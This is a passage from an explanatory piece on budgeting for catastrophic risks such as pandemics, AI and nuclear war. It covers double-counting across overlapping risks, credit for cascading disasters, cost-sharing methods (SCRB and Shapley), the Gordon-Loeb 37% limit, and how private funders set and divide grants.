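The rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer works once a catastrophe can kill people, so a planner has to calculate the result for each combination of programmes directly. With two threats there are four combinations to compare, and each additional threat doubles the number.

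Martin and Pindyck also warn that values of life are hard to add up across a country. Seven times lifetime consumption for every American comes to about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of American GDP over the next 40 years. If they use two or three times lifetime consumption, ending pandemics is still worth 4–9% of consumption, or $0.5–1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that year was about $8 billion. The estimate for ending pandemics is only an upper limit, but the gap between it and the CDC's budget leaves plenty of room for other programmes.

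### How the list of risks moves money

All these calculations start from a fixed list of risks, but somebody has to decide what counts as one risk. For example, Martin and Pindyck list nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism separately, but note that combining them would make sense if one policy would prevent both.

How risks are listed matters most when a planner divides the money equally. A foundation that divides $12 billion equally among pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and AI gives each $3 billion. If it then splits pandemics into natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and biological attacks because they need different experts, each of the six risks gets $2 billion. Money for pandemics doubles to $6 billion and each of the other three risks loses $1 billion, although nobody has learned anything new about the dangers.

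| Risk | Budget with four headings | Budget with six headings |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Nuclear war | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Asteroids | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| AI | $3 billion | $2 billion |

The AI specialists would then have a good reason to ask for separate headings for accidents and deliberate misuse.

Elga and colleagues found that people tend to spread money too evenly across risks. In their experiments, 2,072 participants divided a fixed budget between several independent existential risks. The participants responded sensibly to how much difference the money would make to each risk, but gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

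This is weaker evidence of waste than it may seem. The best budgets were uneven partly because some of the risks were so deadly. In one example from the forum discussion, the chances of surviving three catastrophes were 2%, 9% and 43%, so humanity had less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all of them. For risks below 10%, overlooking that survival probabilities multiply would be a much smaller mistake. An equal split could still waste a lot of money if one risk was ten times as likely as another or much cheaper to reduce, but the participants took at least the effect of the money into account.

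Officials usually compare projects one at a time, by the risk reduction each buys per dollar. Elga and his colleagues recommend showing them several complete budgets instead, each labelled with its effect on the overall chance of catastrophe. An official would then choose between, say, a plan that lowers the total risk from 17% to 16% and one that lowers it to 15.5%. The labels would be only as accurate as the estimates behind them, but changing the number of headings would not affect the labels.

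A longer list can also increase the total budget if a government asks people what they would pay to remove each risk separately. Some increase is reasonable. In Martin and Pindyck's 2015 model, with a risk aversion of 2, removing half of a risk is worth slightly more than half as much as removing all of it. If removing the whole risk is worth 10% of consumption, removing half is worth 5.3%, so the two halves add up to about 10.5%. Even if the government divided the risk into thousands of pieces, the total would never exceed 11.1%.

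In real surveys, the gap between separate and combined valuations can be much larger. Suppose an official had asked the households in the 1991 bird survey about a hundred flocks of 2,000 birds, one flock at a time. At $80 a flock, the answers would add up to $8,000 per household for birds that people valued at $88 as a group. People with consistent preferences and a risk aversion of 2 would pay $80 for one flock only if saving all the birds was worth 99.9% of everything they consumed. Poor survey design may explain much of the result, but a government that surveyed the public about catastrophes could easily make the same mistakes.

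Asking about all the risks together avoids this inflation, but the government must then divide the total. It could divide it in proportion to the expected harm from each risk or, better, according to what further spending on each would achieve. If pandemics account for 30% of the expected harm, natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and biological attacks together also account for 30%, so listing them separately doesn't change their combined budget as long as the government doesn't count the same deaths twice.

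## What happens when risks, or their remedies, overlap?

A government can count the same deaths twice even if the risks on its list look separate. Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to design a virus that causes a pandemic. AI specialists and biologists could each include the deaths in their estimates, so one event would support two budgets. Risks can also overlap because one disaster makes another more likely, as when a war destroys hospitals and crowds refugees into camps where disease spreads. Remedies overlap when one purchase protects against several dangers. Disease surveillance can detect both natural outbreaks and biological attacks, and food reserves would help after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. Secure communications between governments could help them avoid a war or coordinate their response to a pandemic.

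Listing the same item twice makes a total budget too large. Overlooking a link between disasters, or a second use for a remedy, usually makes a good programme look worse than it is.

### One event under two headings

Suppose specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6% and the chance of a biological one at 3%. Both figures include a 2% chance of a pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help. The chance of at least one of these events is

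6% + 3% − 2% = 7%

If a government spends an illustrative $10 billion for each percentage point of risk, adding the two headings gives a budget of $90 billion. Subtracting the 2 percentage points counted twice reduces the budget to $70 billion. This correction applies only when one event is counted under both headings. If an AI accident and a natural pandemic happen in the same decade, people suffer both, so the total should include the harm from each.

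A planner can avoid the subtraction by listing pathways to disaster instead of fields of expertise, so that each pathway appears once.

| Pathway | Chance | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe without an engineered pandemic | 4% | $40 billion |
| Pandemic engineered with AI's help | 2% | $20 billion |
| Biological catastrophe without AI's help | 1% | $10 billion |
| Total | 7% | $70 billion |

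The total no longer depends on the labels, but the figure for AI still does. It is $60 billion if the AI programme takes charge of the shared pathway and $40 billion if the biology programme does. Anyone who judges an AI safety budget against a benchmark needs to know which figure they have. The shared $20 billion should go wherever it would stop the most attacks, which might be safeguards on AI models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or vaccines.

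National risk registers only partly deal with this problem. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) sorts 89 risks into nine themes and acknowledges that several would fit under more than one. It gives each risk a single entry, which prevents the simplest duplication. But an AI-engineered pandemic could still fall under pandemics, biological terrorist attacks, AI, and engineering biology. The government assesses the last two separately, as long-term "chronic" risks. A planner who set a budget for each of the four could count the same pathway four times.

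The government didn't design its scores to be added together. It rates each emergency's likelihood from 1 to 5, and a 4 covers everything from 5% to 25%, so the double-counted 9% and the correct 7% would both score 4. It also assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. A steady danger with a 5% chance of causing a disaster in two years has about a 12% chance in five, so a planner should convert the figures to the same period before combining them.

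Grouping can cause the opposite error. The UK government combines some of its most sensitive risks and publishes the average of their scores. If a group contains three unrelated attacks, each with a 4% chance, the average is 4%, but the chance of at least one attack is 11.5%. A budget based on the average would be far too small for the group. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists as an open question whether the national assessment should group risks under headings such as "pandemics" and present only one worst-case scenario for each.

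Expert surveys can count an event twice in the same way. If a survey asks about AI in one question and engineered pandemics in another, a respondent may include a pandemic engineered with the help of AI in both answers. Survey designers can tell respondents which answer should include such events, or also ask for the total chance of a catastrophe. If the separate answers add up to 9% and the same people put the total at 7%, the two-point difference is probably overlap.

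### When one disaster leads to another

A programme that prevents a war should get credit for any pandemic the war would have caused. Suppose the chance of a major war in the next decade is 4%. The chance of a severe pandemic is 10% if there is no war and 25% if there is one. Preventing the war then lowers the overall chance of a pandemic by

4% × (25% − 10%) = 0.6 percentage points

If a severe pandemic costs $16 trillion, as Covid-19 did, this reduction is worth $96 billion on top of the direct benefit of avoiding the war. Multiplying 4% by the full 25% would overstate the value at $160 billion, because some of those pandemics would have happened even without the war.

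The credit shrinks if the government also fights pandemics directly. Suppose better vaccines would halve the cost of any pandemic. Alone, the vaccines would save $848 billion in expected pandemic losses, and the war programme would save $96 billion. Together they would save $896 billion, not $944 billion, because the vaccines would already have halved the cost of the pandemics that the war programme prevents. If the government credits each programme with its full separate benefit, it counts $48 billion twice.

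The figures above are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review of the British government's 2019 risk assessment, calls quantifying the links between risks "very challenging". It recommends a study across government to map them, and suggests workshops where people responsible for different risks can look for consequences that a single department would miss. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry document treats it as an open question how officials should include these links in their estimates of likelihood and impact.

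British agencies describe some links between risks in words. The 2025 register warns that a pandemic could kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against the bacterial infections that often follow viral ones. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes how a national power failure could quickly disrupt water, transport and communications. It also requires the officials responsible for each risk to show how long-term problems such as climate change and AI make emergencies worse. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) treats "combined events" as a separate theme in its assessment of health hazards.

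The British government scores each emergency in its national risk lists for its effects on health, essential services, the economy and four other areas. *Common cascade risk models and how to use them*, a guide for analysts, therefore goes too far when it says the lists do not consider the risks' consequences. But the scores don't measure how much a war raises the chance of a pandemic, which a planner needs to know to work out the credit.

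A planner who has no estimate of the link can ask how strong it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a programme that would prevent the war costs $50 billion more than its direct benefits. It would be worth buying if war raised the chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by at least 7.8 percentage points, since 4% × 7.8% × $16 trillion is about $50 billion. Specialists may be able to say whether the true effect is above or below that threshold even if they can't agree on a figure.

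They should also check that the war would cause the pandemic. If economic collapse makes both more likely, wars and pandemics will tend to occur together, but a peace treaty that doesn't repair the economy may do little to prevent a pandemic.

### One remedy for several risks

Martin and Pindyck treat risks that share a remedy as a single risk. They assume that nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism each occur at a rate of 4% a year, and that a nuclear attack reduces consumption by an average of 5.6% and a biological attack by 3%. If one policy would prevent both, the combined risk has a rate of 8% a year and an average loss of 4.3%, because half of the attacks would be nuclear.

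With a risk aversion of 2, preventing both kinds of attack is worth 12.6% of consumption whether the government uses one policy or two, but a single policy can cost less. With a risk aversion of 4, the government should prevent nuclear terrorism but not pay 3% of consumption for a separate bioterrorism programme. Extending the nuclear programme to biological attacks would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 1.9% of consumption. A planner who assessed the two risks separately would miss this option.

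The same method works for a remedy that prevents only some of the disasters, and different shares of each. Suppose disease surveillance would prevent 30% of pandemics and 10% of biological attacks. On Martin and Pindyck's scale, where the benefits of different programmes add up, pandemics have a value of 0.189 and bioterrorism 0.049. The surveillance is therefore worth

30% × 0.189 + 10% × 0.049 = 0.062

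which converts to 5.8% of consumption. Counting only the pandemics would give 5.4%. In this case the second use adds little, so a planner could reasonably ignore it. It would matter more for food reserves, if they helped about equally after several different disasters.

Bundling doesn't account for links like the one between war and pandemics. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the attacks in a bundle are still independent, so a nuclear attack doesn't make a biological one more likely.

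### Dividing the bill

A treasury that controls all the money can decide whether to buy a shared remedy without dividing its cost. It only has to compare the cost with the benefits and check that each additional use is worth its added cost. But separate departments need to agree on who pays. If three departments each budget for the whole cost of an $84 million network, their combined budgets will show $252 million of spending.

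Dam builders have had to divide shared costs for decades, because one reservoir can control floods, generate electricity and supply water. According to the US Army Corps of Engineers, American agencies agreed in 1954 to prefer the separable costs–remaining benefits method. It charges each purpose its separable cost, which is the amount that including that purpose adds to the total cost. The rest, called the joint cost, is divided among the purposes in proportion to their remaining benefits.

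Economists also use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. They suppose that the users join the project one at a time, calculate the cost each user adds by joining, and charge each user the average of that added cost over every possible order.

Suppose a health department, a defence department and an agriculture department all need to detect disease outbreaks. They could build separate networks or share one.

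| Users of the network | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Health only | $60 million |
| Defence only | $40 million |
| Agriculture only | $20 million |
| Health and defence | $72 million |
| Health and agriculture | $66 million |
| Defence and agriculture | $54 million |
| All three | $84 million |

Three separate networks would cost $120 million, so sharing saves $36 million a year. Suppose the benefits are worth $70 million to health, $50 million to defence and $25 million to agriculture. Each department would then be willing to pay for its own network, but wouldn't pay more than the cost of that network to join a shared one.

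Under SCRB, health's separable cost is $84 million − $54 million = $30 million, because the other two departments could share a network for $54 million. Health would otherwise pay $60 million for its own network, so its remaining benefit is $60 million − $30 million = $30 million. The three departments' separable costs total $60 million, leaving $24 million in joint costs to share.

The Shapley value for health is the average of what it adds across the six possible joining orders. Health joins first in two of them and adds $60 million each time. It adds $32 million if it joins after defence alone, $46 million after agriculture alone, and $30 million in each of the two orders where it joins last. The average is $43 million.

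| $ million a year | Health | Defence | Agriculture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable cost | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| Remaining benefit | 30 | 22 | 8 | 60 |
| Share of joint cost | 12 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 24 |
| **Charge under SCRB** | **42** | **26.8** | **15.2** | **84** |
| **Charge under the Shapley value** | **43** | **27** | **14** | **84** |

The two methods give similar charges here, and under both, every department pays less than its own network would cost. The charges can differ more when a department has little to gain. If the network were worth only $13 million to agriculture, SCRB would lower agriculture's charge to about $12.5 million. The Shapley value is calculated from costs alone, so agriculture's charge would still be $14 million and it would do better to withdraw. Health and defence would then pay $72 million between them, slightly more than they would pay under SCRB with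 agriculture included.

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, tested both methods on a water system for 18 Swedish municipalities, which they combined into six groups. Three of the groups could have supplied themselves for 27.26 million kronor. They would have paid 29.80 million to join the full system under SCRB and 27.69 million under the Shapley value, so either method would have left them better off on their own. Under SCRB, one group's bill also fell by 160,000 kronor even though the total cost rose by 4 million. Young and his colleagues conclude that SCRB may be one of the worst methods in terms of fairness.

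In *The efficiency and equity of cost allocation methods for multipurpose water projects*, Loughlin (1977) had judged SCRB more favorably. He compared it with two other methods used for water projects and found that only SCRB met all three of his efficiency tests. The two verdicts are compatible because Loughlin was testing efficiency and did not include the Shapley value in his comparison.

For catastrophe programmes, SCRB's advantage is that it needs fewer cost estimates than the Shapley value. With six users, SCRB needs 13 figures, covering the cost of serving each user alone, each group of five, and all six together. The Shapley value needs the cost of serving each of the 63 possible groups. With ten users, SCRB needs 21 figures and the Shapley value needs 1,023. Few governments could estimate the cost of a disease network for 1,023 different groups, and most of the estimates would be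 guesses. But SCRB also needs each user's benefit when that is lower than the cost of serving the user alone, and specialists are likely to dispute the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

Young and colleagues also see merit in dividing costs in proportion to a simple measure such as population, if the users think it fair and nobody disputes the figures. Each user's share would still need to be compared with what it would cost that user to act alone. In their Swedish case, dividing costs by population would have charged the group around Malmö 34.22 million kronor for water it could have supplied itself for 20.81 million.

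### General resilience or a programme for each risk?

Some governments take shared remedies much further and prepare for whole classes of disaster at once. The UK government lists 95 risks in its 2026 register, but plans for consequences that many of them share, such as interrupted services and large numbers of casualties. It maintains stockpiles and expert response teams for use in any emergency. The main argument for this approach is that no list of risks is complete. A team that can restore clean water will be useful after a flood, a cyber attack or an event nobody predicted.

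The Royal Academy of Engineering also favours preparing for uncertainty rather than for particular versions of a risk. It advises governments to prioritise disasters by their impact and by how prepared the government is, giving less weight to likelihood. The Hazards Forum warned a House of Lords committee on national resilience that organisations under short-term pressure tend to choose efficiency over resilience and gradually lose the spare capacity that protects them from rare disasters.

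Spare capacity costs money every year, however, and a programme aimed at one risk may achieve more with the same funds. Suppose a country faces eight risks, each with an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and has $100 million to spend. A specific programme would reduce one of the losses by 20%, saving $200 million. A general reserve would reduce all eight by 3%, saving $240 million. If the reserve turned out to be useless against two of the risks, it would save only $180 million, less than the specific programme. If dangers missing from the list added another $1 billion of expected loss, and the reserve reduced that by 3% too, it would save $210 million, slightly more than the programme. The choice can therefore depend on how many risks a general measure helps with, and its supporters have a reason to overcount them.

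Britain's experience with pandemics shows how easily a planner can overestimate the number of dangers that one measure covers. Before 2023, the government based its main pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza and assumed that much of the plan would also work for other respiratory diseases. Covid-19 spread in much the same way as influenza, but the country was badly prepared for it, and the government has since begun using several varied scenarios. The failure doesn't discredit general preparation, because the plan was designed for one kind of illness and only assumed to suit others. The Academy supports general resilience but warns that different versions of the same risk may require different responses.

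General resilience also helps mostly after a disaster has begun. Food reserves could save many lives after an asteroid impact, but preventing the impact would require a telescope and a spacecraft. If a disaster would leave no survivors, only prevention can help. Some prevention can still be general. For example, secure communications between rival governments could lower the risk of war in many crises.

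The size of the disaster matters too. The UK government gives its highest score for fatalities to any event that kills more than 1,000 people. A stockpile that is ample for an event near that threshold could run out within hours in a catastrophe that kills millions. A catastrophic-risk budget should therefore count only the part of general resilience that would still work in a catastrophe.

A shared remedy can also fail against several risks at once. If the disease surveillance network, the food reserve and the emergency services all depend on the same communications system, a power failure that disables it will weaken the response to every risk on the list. The government's 2026 guide advises companies to check whether their emergency plans would still work if power and water failed together. A planner could do the same for a shared network, and spend part of the savings from sharing on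 a backup. The three departments in the example save $36 million a year by sharing, so they could pay $10 million a year for a second communications link and still spend $26 million a year less than they would on separate networks.

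## How does a funder get from a reference point to a budget?

Even after a planner corrects a reference point for the number of risks and any overlap between them, it provides only a ceiling or a starting figure for the budget. If a comparison with road safety implies that removing the danger of a pandemic would be worth $5 billion a year, a health ministry with one good project costing $300 million should still spend only $300 million, while a ministry with many good projects might sensibly spend $3 billion. The right total and the best way to divide it between risks both depend on the marginal return.

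### Dividing a fixed sum

Suppose a funder has $10 billion to divide between three risks. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the money spent on a risk brings the same benefit. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion then helps as much as going from $2 billion to $4 billion. The benefit of spending x on a risk is

benefit = w × ln(x)

where w is the risk's weight, which depends on how much harm the risk could do and how well money reduces it. The next dollar brings a benefit of w ÷ x. If that dollar would do more good on one risk than on another, the funder should move money towards it, and should keep doing so until w ÷ x is the same for every risk. Each risk then gets a share of the budget equal to its share of the total weight:

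x = budget × w ÷ sum of the weights

With weights of 6, 3 and 1, the $10 billion divides into $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion.

The rule works for any number of risks. If the funder adds a fourth risk with a weight of 2, the original three get $5 billion, $2.5 billion and $0.83 billion, still in the ratio 6:3:1. If the funder instead splits the $3 billion risk into two headings with weights of 2 and 1, those headings still get $3 billion in total, whereas an equal split across headings would increase that risk's share.

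A large risk doesn't always have a large weight. Gordon and Loeb show in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) that a company may do better to protect moderately vulnerable data than its most vulnerable data, which may be too expensive to secure. Similarly, a funder could give almost no weight to preventing huge volcanic eruptions, since nobody knows how to stop one, but substantial weight to food reserves.

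The best split also depends on how quickly returns fall. The table shows how the $10 billion should be divided under three assumptions, with an equal split for comparison.

| Benefit of the next dollar | Weight of 6 | Weight of 3 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (w ÷ √x) | $7.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Logarithmic returns (w ÷ x) | $6.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
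| Falls steeply (w ÷ x²) | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Equal split | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |

If returns are logarithmic, splitting $10 billion equally among the risks does as much good as splitting $8.2 billion in proportion to their weights. That loss is moderate, and a funder who has no idea which risk deserves the most weight can't do better than an equal split. The loss is smaller when returns fall more steeply, because each risk then runs out of good projects sooner.

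A funder's budget should also take into account what others already spend. Suppose governments spend $5 billion on the risk with a weight of 3 and nothing on the other two. The funder should then give that risk nothing and divide its $10 billion between the other two in the ratio 6:1, or about $8.6 billion and $1.4 billion. Even at those amounts, another dollar on either of them would do more good than another dollar on the risk governments already fund.

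If returns were exactly logarithmic, the first dollar spent on any risk would be infinitely valuable, so even a trivial risk would get some money. But real projects have a minimum size, so a funder can drop any risk whose share of the budget is too small to pay for one.

### From a split to a total

The same rule can set the total if the funder measures the weights in money. With weights of $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion, the next dollar spent on each risk prevents one dollar of harm when the total reaches $10 billion. A funder who requires $2 of benefit from the last dollar should stop at $5 billion. Funders call this minimum return a bar. Under logarithmic returns, the right total is the sum of the weights divided by the bar.

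A larger budget therefore means a lower bar. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, scores charities against a fixed benchmark of good done per dollar. In late 2025, its threshold was 8 times the benchmark. As it came to expect more money in 2026, it lowered the threshold to 6 times and estimated that this might lead to about $90 million in extra grants that year.

If returns are logarithmic, lowering a bar from 8 to 6 would raise spending by a third. The $90 million is about 23% of the $397 million that GiveWell directed in 2024, so returns may be falling somewhat faster than logarithmically. The comparison is rough because GiveWell's total was growing for other reasons and the $90 million is a forecast. Funders of catastrophe prevention have no equivalent figures.

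### Does the 37% limit apply to catastrophes?

A funder who can't estimate marginal returns might use Gordon and Loeb's limit, which caps spending on protection at about 37% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb consider a company whose expected loss from a data breach is the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack succeeds, times the cost of the breach. Security spending lowers the probability that an attack succeeds.

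*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) restates the conditions: a system with no vulnerability stays that way, spending nothing leaves the probability of a breach unchanged, and each further dollar lowers that probability by less than the one before. Gordon and Loeb prove the limit for two families of curves that meet these conditions, and find that the best budget is usually much smaller than the limit.

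An invented example from one of these families shows why. A company expects to lose $2 million, and spending z million dollars on security divides that expected loss by 2z + 1.

| Spending | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |
| $0.5 million | $1.00 million | $1.50 million |
| $1.0 million | $0.67 million | $1.67 million |
| $1.5 million | $0.50 million | $2.00 million |

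The company should spend $0.5 million, a quarter of the expected loss. That fraction wouldn't rise if security were more effective, because little risk would soon be left to reduce, or if it were less effective, because the money would buy too little protection.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was the limit for every curve that meets their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, proved that it isn't. He started with protection that becomes perfect at a finite price, and built curves for which the best budget comes close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a technical condition about the smoothness of the curve, it came close to 100%. Suppose a laboratory can remove an expected loss of $100 million by sealing its building for $90 million, and each dollar removes about as much of the loss as the last. It should spend the whole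 $90 million, because stopping halfway would leave $50 million of expected loss that it could remove for $45 million. (The 37% limit still holds for the exponential curve in Jones's model.)

Catastrophe programmes often have to be bought in large pieces, which violates the conditions more severely. A half-built asteroid telescope finds no asteroids, so almost all of the benefit comes from the last few million dollars. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first examples that exceeded 37%. In some of them, spending has little effect at first and much more later.

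The limit is also less reliable against an intelligent opponent. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* treats the probability of an attack as fixed, but terrorists can study a country's defences and choose how hard to attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the model and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the full potential loss. This objection matters for bioterrorism and war but not for planetary defence, because an asteroid can't respond to defences.

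Even where the limit holds, it assumes that the company finds the best set of security measures for any given sum, as *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out. Researchers still disagree about which AI safety methods work, so an AI funder could stay well under 37% and reduce risk very little.

The strongest reason for caution is Gordon and Loeb's own statement that they did not intend the model for national or public assets, or for losses that could be catastrophic. The model assumes that a company is indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million, but few people would be if the larger loss meant ruin. A government can meet part of this objection by replacing the expected loss with the amount its citizens would pay to remove the risk, which accounts for their fear of ruin. This would not solve the problems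 of large projects and intelligent opponents.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* extends the model to controls on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. That seems reasonable for a company worried about a mistaken payment or a leaked file. For a catastrophe, a budget above 37% of the expected loss is a reason to recheck the assumptions, but not enough to reject the budget.

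The original model also covers a single period, whereas real defences wear out and attacks come in bursts. Callegaro and colleagues let each attack temporarily raise the chance of another, and let the value of past security spending decay. In one of their simulations, letting attacks set off others raises the long-run average attack rate from 27 to 67.5. They find that a company does considerably better if it raises spending when a burst begins than if it follows a fixed plan. Catastrophe funders could do the same by keeping some money in reserve for dangers that give warning, for example through a string of small biological attacks. This would not help against a single disaster that comes without warning.

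### How private funders decide

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, divides money between broad purposes by judgement and chooses grants by their marginal returns. The purposes follow what it calls worldviews, sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four, which emphasise global health, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people.

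The foundation generally funds worldviews according to how credible it finds them, and says it has no precise formula. It doubts that anyone can compare a chicken's suffering, a child's death and the loss of humanity's future on one scale. It also makes the practical argument that each worldview offers a limited number of excellent projects, so a funder who backed only one would end up paying for weak projects while strong ones elsewhere went unfunded. Only the practical argument follows from marginal returns. A share for catastrophic risk based on credibility is much like an anchor, because two people who both take the risk seriously could defend 20% and 40% without either being able to prove the other wrong.

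Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* sets out a numerical bar for choosing grants, especially in global health. The foundation's unit of value is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and it counts a year of healthy life as about 100,000 units. It wants at least 2,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $50. A grant can also qualify with a 10% chance of a very large return. For example, the foundation gave $350,000 to a team developing a portable scanner for lead in paint. Regulators would have to approve the scanner, use it and act on the results, so staff had estimated the probability of each step. They expected the grant to save about 23,000 years of healthy life, or 6,500 units per dollar.

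Coefficient Giving's bar rises when it finds more excellent projects and falls when it has more money to give. If one cause has too few projects above the bar and another has too many, the foundation shifts money until the last dollar does about equal good in both. This comparison requires a common scale, which the foundation doubts exists between worldviews, so the two approaches fit together best if it compares last dollars mainly within a worldview.

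The foundation doesn't claim that its global health bar applies to catastrophic risk, but it is easy to calculate what the bar would require there. If each death means losing 40 years of healthy life, $50 per healthy year comes to $2,000 per death avoided. A $1 million grant would then have to prevent 500 expected deaths, which it could do by lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 1 in 10 million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a grant-maker would have to estimate each step between the grant and the reduction in risk, as the staff did for the lead scanner, and most of the steps would be harder to check.

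The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, asks evaluators directly for marginal returns. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), each of twelve evaluators drew a curve for every applicant they assessed, showing how much good further money would do. They revised these curves after talking to one another. Tallinn drew curves for how much he wanted to defer to each evaluator, and software combined all the curves to recommend grants.

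In a simplified version, an evaluator gives the first $100,000 for a virology group a score of 9, the next $100,000 for that group a 4, and the first $100,000 for an AI policy group a 6. The virology group gets the first $100,000 and the policy group gets the second. The virology group gets another $100,000 only if the funder has $300,000 to spend. A simple ranking of applicants would have fully funded the virology group before giving the policy group anything.

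The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used this process to recommend $34.3 million of grants in 2025, although its staff had expected $10–20 million. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists the fund's earlier rounds. Including 2025, SFF has exceeded its own estimate in 8 of 12 rounds since 2019 and has never fallen short. This suggests that SFF treats its estimate as a starting figure and adjusts it in response to the applications, though a funder with growing wealth would produce the same pattern.

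Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can differ more than thirtyfold in what they recommend for the same applicant. The main group of six recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, while a group of three concerned with freedom recommended $1.56 million. Some of the gap may come from how the process divides responsibility for funding an applicant, but its size still shows how uncertain the weights are. SFF also sets some budgets before anyone has read an application. For 2026 it expects to distribute $20–40 million in total, and it has given the same range of $2–4 million to each of five headings: freedom, fairness, climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Marginal returns therefore affect only how the money is divided within each heading.

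SFF is small beside the largest recent commitments. Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety in 2025 were more than ten times as large. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks, without saying how much would go to each. The funder bulletin's estimate of the foundation's grants for 2026 is 1% of the $25 billion. The gap is partly the foundation's choice, but even a funder trying to spend quickly can't spend $25 billion well in a year.

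### How fast can a programme grow?

The number of trained people is often the tightest limit on how much a field can spend well. Suppose a research field has 1,000 people, and 200 of them are experienced enough to supervise one newcomer each per year. The field can then add 200 people a year, or 20%, whatever its budget. If researchers cost $300,000 each, the field can use $360 million in the next year. A funder who offered $700 million would mostly raise salaries or pay for badly supervised work. The funder could do more good by paying experienced researchers to teach, which would lower the field's output this year but allow faster growth later.

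Fundable projects can run out as well, because someone has to start an organisation before a donor can support it. The number of grant-makers also limits spending, since each can investigate only so many applications. To bring in more money and judgement from outside, SFF made $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations as pledges to match other people's donations. An organisation receives the full sum only if it persuades other donors to give.

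Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, is the best-known recent case of fast expansion. It began in May 2020 with about $10 billion. Officials backed several vaccines at once and paid companies to build production lines before trials had finished, knowing that some of the money would be wasted if a vaccine failed. Regulators authorised two vaccines that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. If Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, the $10 billion would pay for itself by preventing less than 0.1% of the damage.

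The speed depended on decades of research into the new type of vaccine, and on drug companies that already had staff, factories and experience of large trials. Once the vaccines were ready, state health departments lacked the people and money to give the injections, so only about 3 million people had received a first dose by the end of 2020, when officials had hoped to have vaccinated 20 million. A budget for a rapid expansion should therefore pay for every stage of the work, including routine ones such as delivery.

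Growth can also do damage if it stops suddenly. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Universities hired scientists and built laboratories expecting further increases, which didn't come. The share of grant applications that succeeded fell from about 30% in 2003 to 20% in 2006. The doubling paid for a lot of research, but a slower and longer rise would probably have wasted fewer careers.

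A funder who delays a programme to plan it better also loses the benefits of starting sooner. Suppose a programme costs $2 billion a year and prevents $5 billion of expected harm. Delaying it by a year forgoes a net benefit of $3 billion. If a hurried start would waste 30% of the first year's money and a careful one would waste none, the hurried programme would still prevent about $3.5 billion of harm for its $2 billion, so it should begin at once. Delay makes sense when a year of planning would greatly improve results for many years, or when the money would otherwise go on something hard to undo.

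SFF's records give a small measured example of what faster grantmaking costs. A full round takes six to eight months, so SFF also makes "speculation grants", which usually arrive within a month of approval. By the end of the 2025 round, about $6.7 million had gone out early to organisations that the evaluators went on to recommend. Of this, $0.59 million, or 9%, exceeded what the evaluators thought they should get. The true cost was probably higher, because this figure leaves out early grants to applicants who received no recommendation. The cost still seems modest for paying people half a year sooner.

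### From an anchor to a first-year budget

A hypothetical country with a GDP of $2.5 trillion wants a single programme for pandemics, AI and nuclear war. It now spends $600 million a year on pandemics, $60 million on AI and $100 million on nuclear war. Its officials choose flood defence as their anchor because the country spends $2 billion a year on it and prevents about 400 deaths, which is $5 million per death prevented.

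1. **Apply the anchor.** Specialists expect an average of 1,200 deaths a year from pandemics, 800 from AI and 400 from nuclear war. At $5 million each, removing the three risks would be worth $12 billion a year.
2. **Remove the overlap.** Both the AI and pandemic figures include 200 deaths from viruses that someone designs with AI. The officials leave these under pandemics, which lowers the value for AI from $4 billion to $3 billion.
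3. **Check the number of risks.** The values now total $11 billion, less than 0.5% of GDP, so the correction for the number of risks is negligible and the officials skip it.
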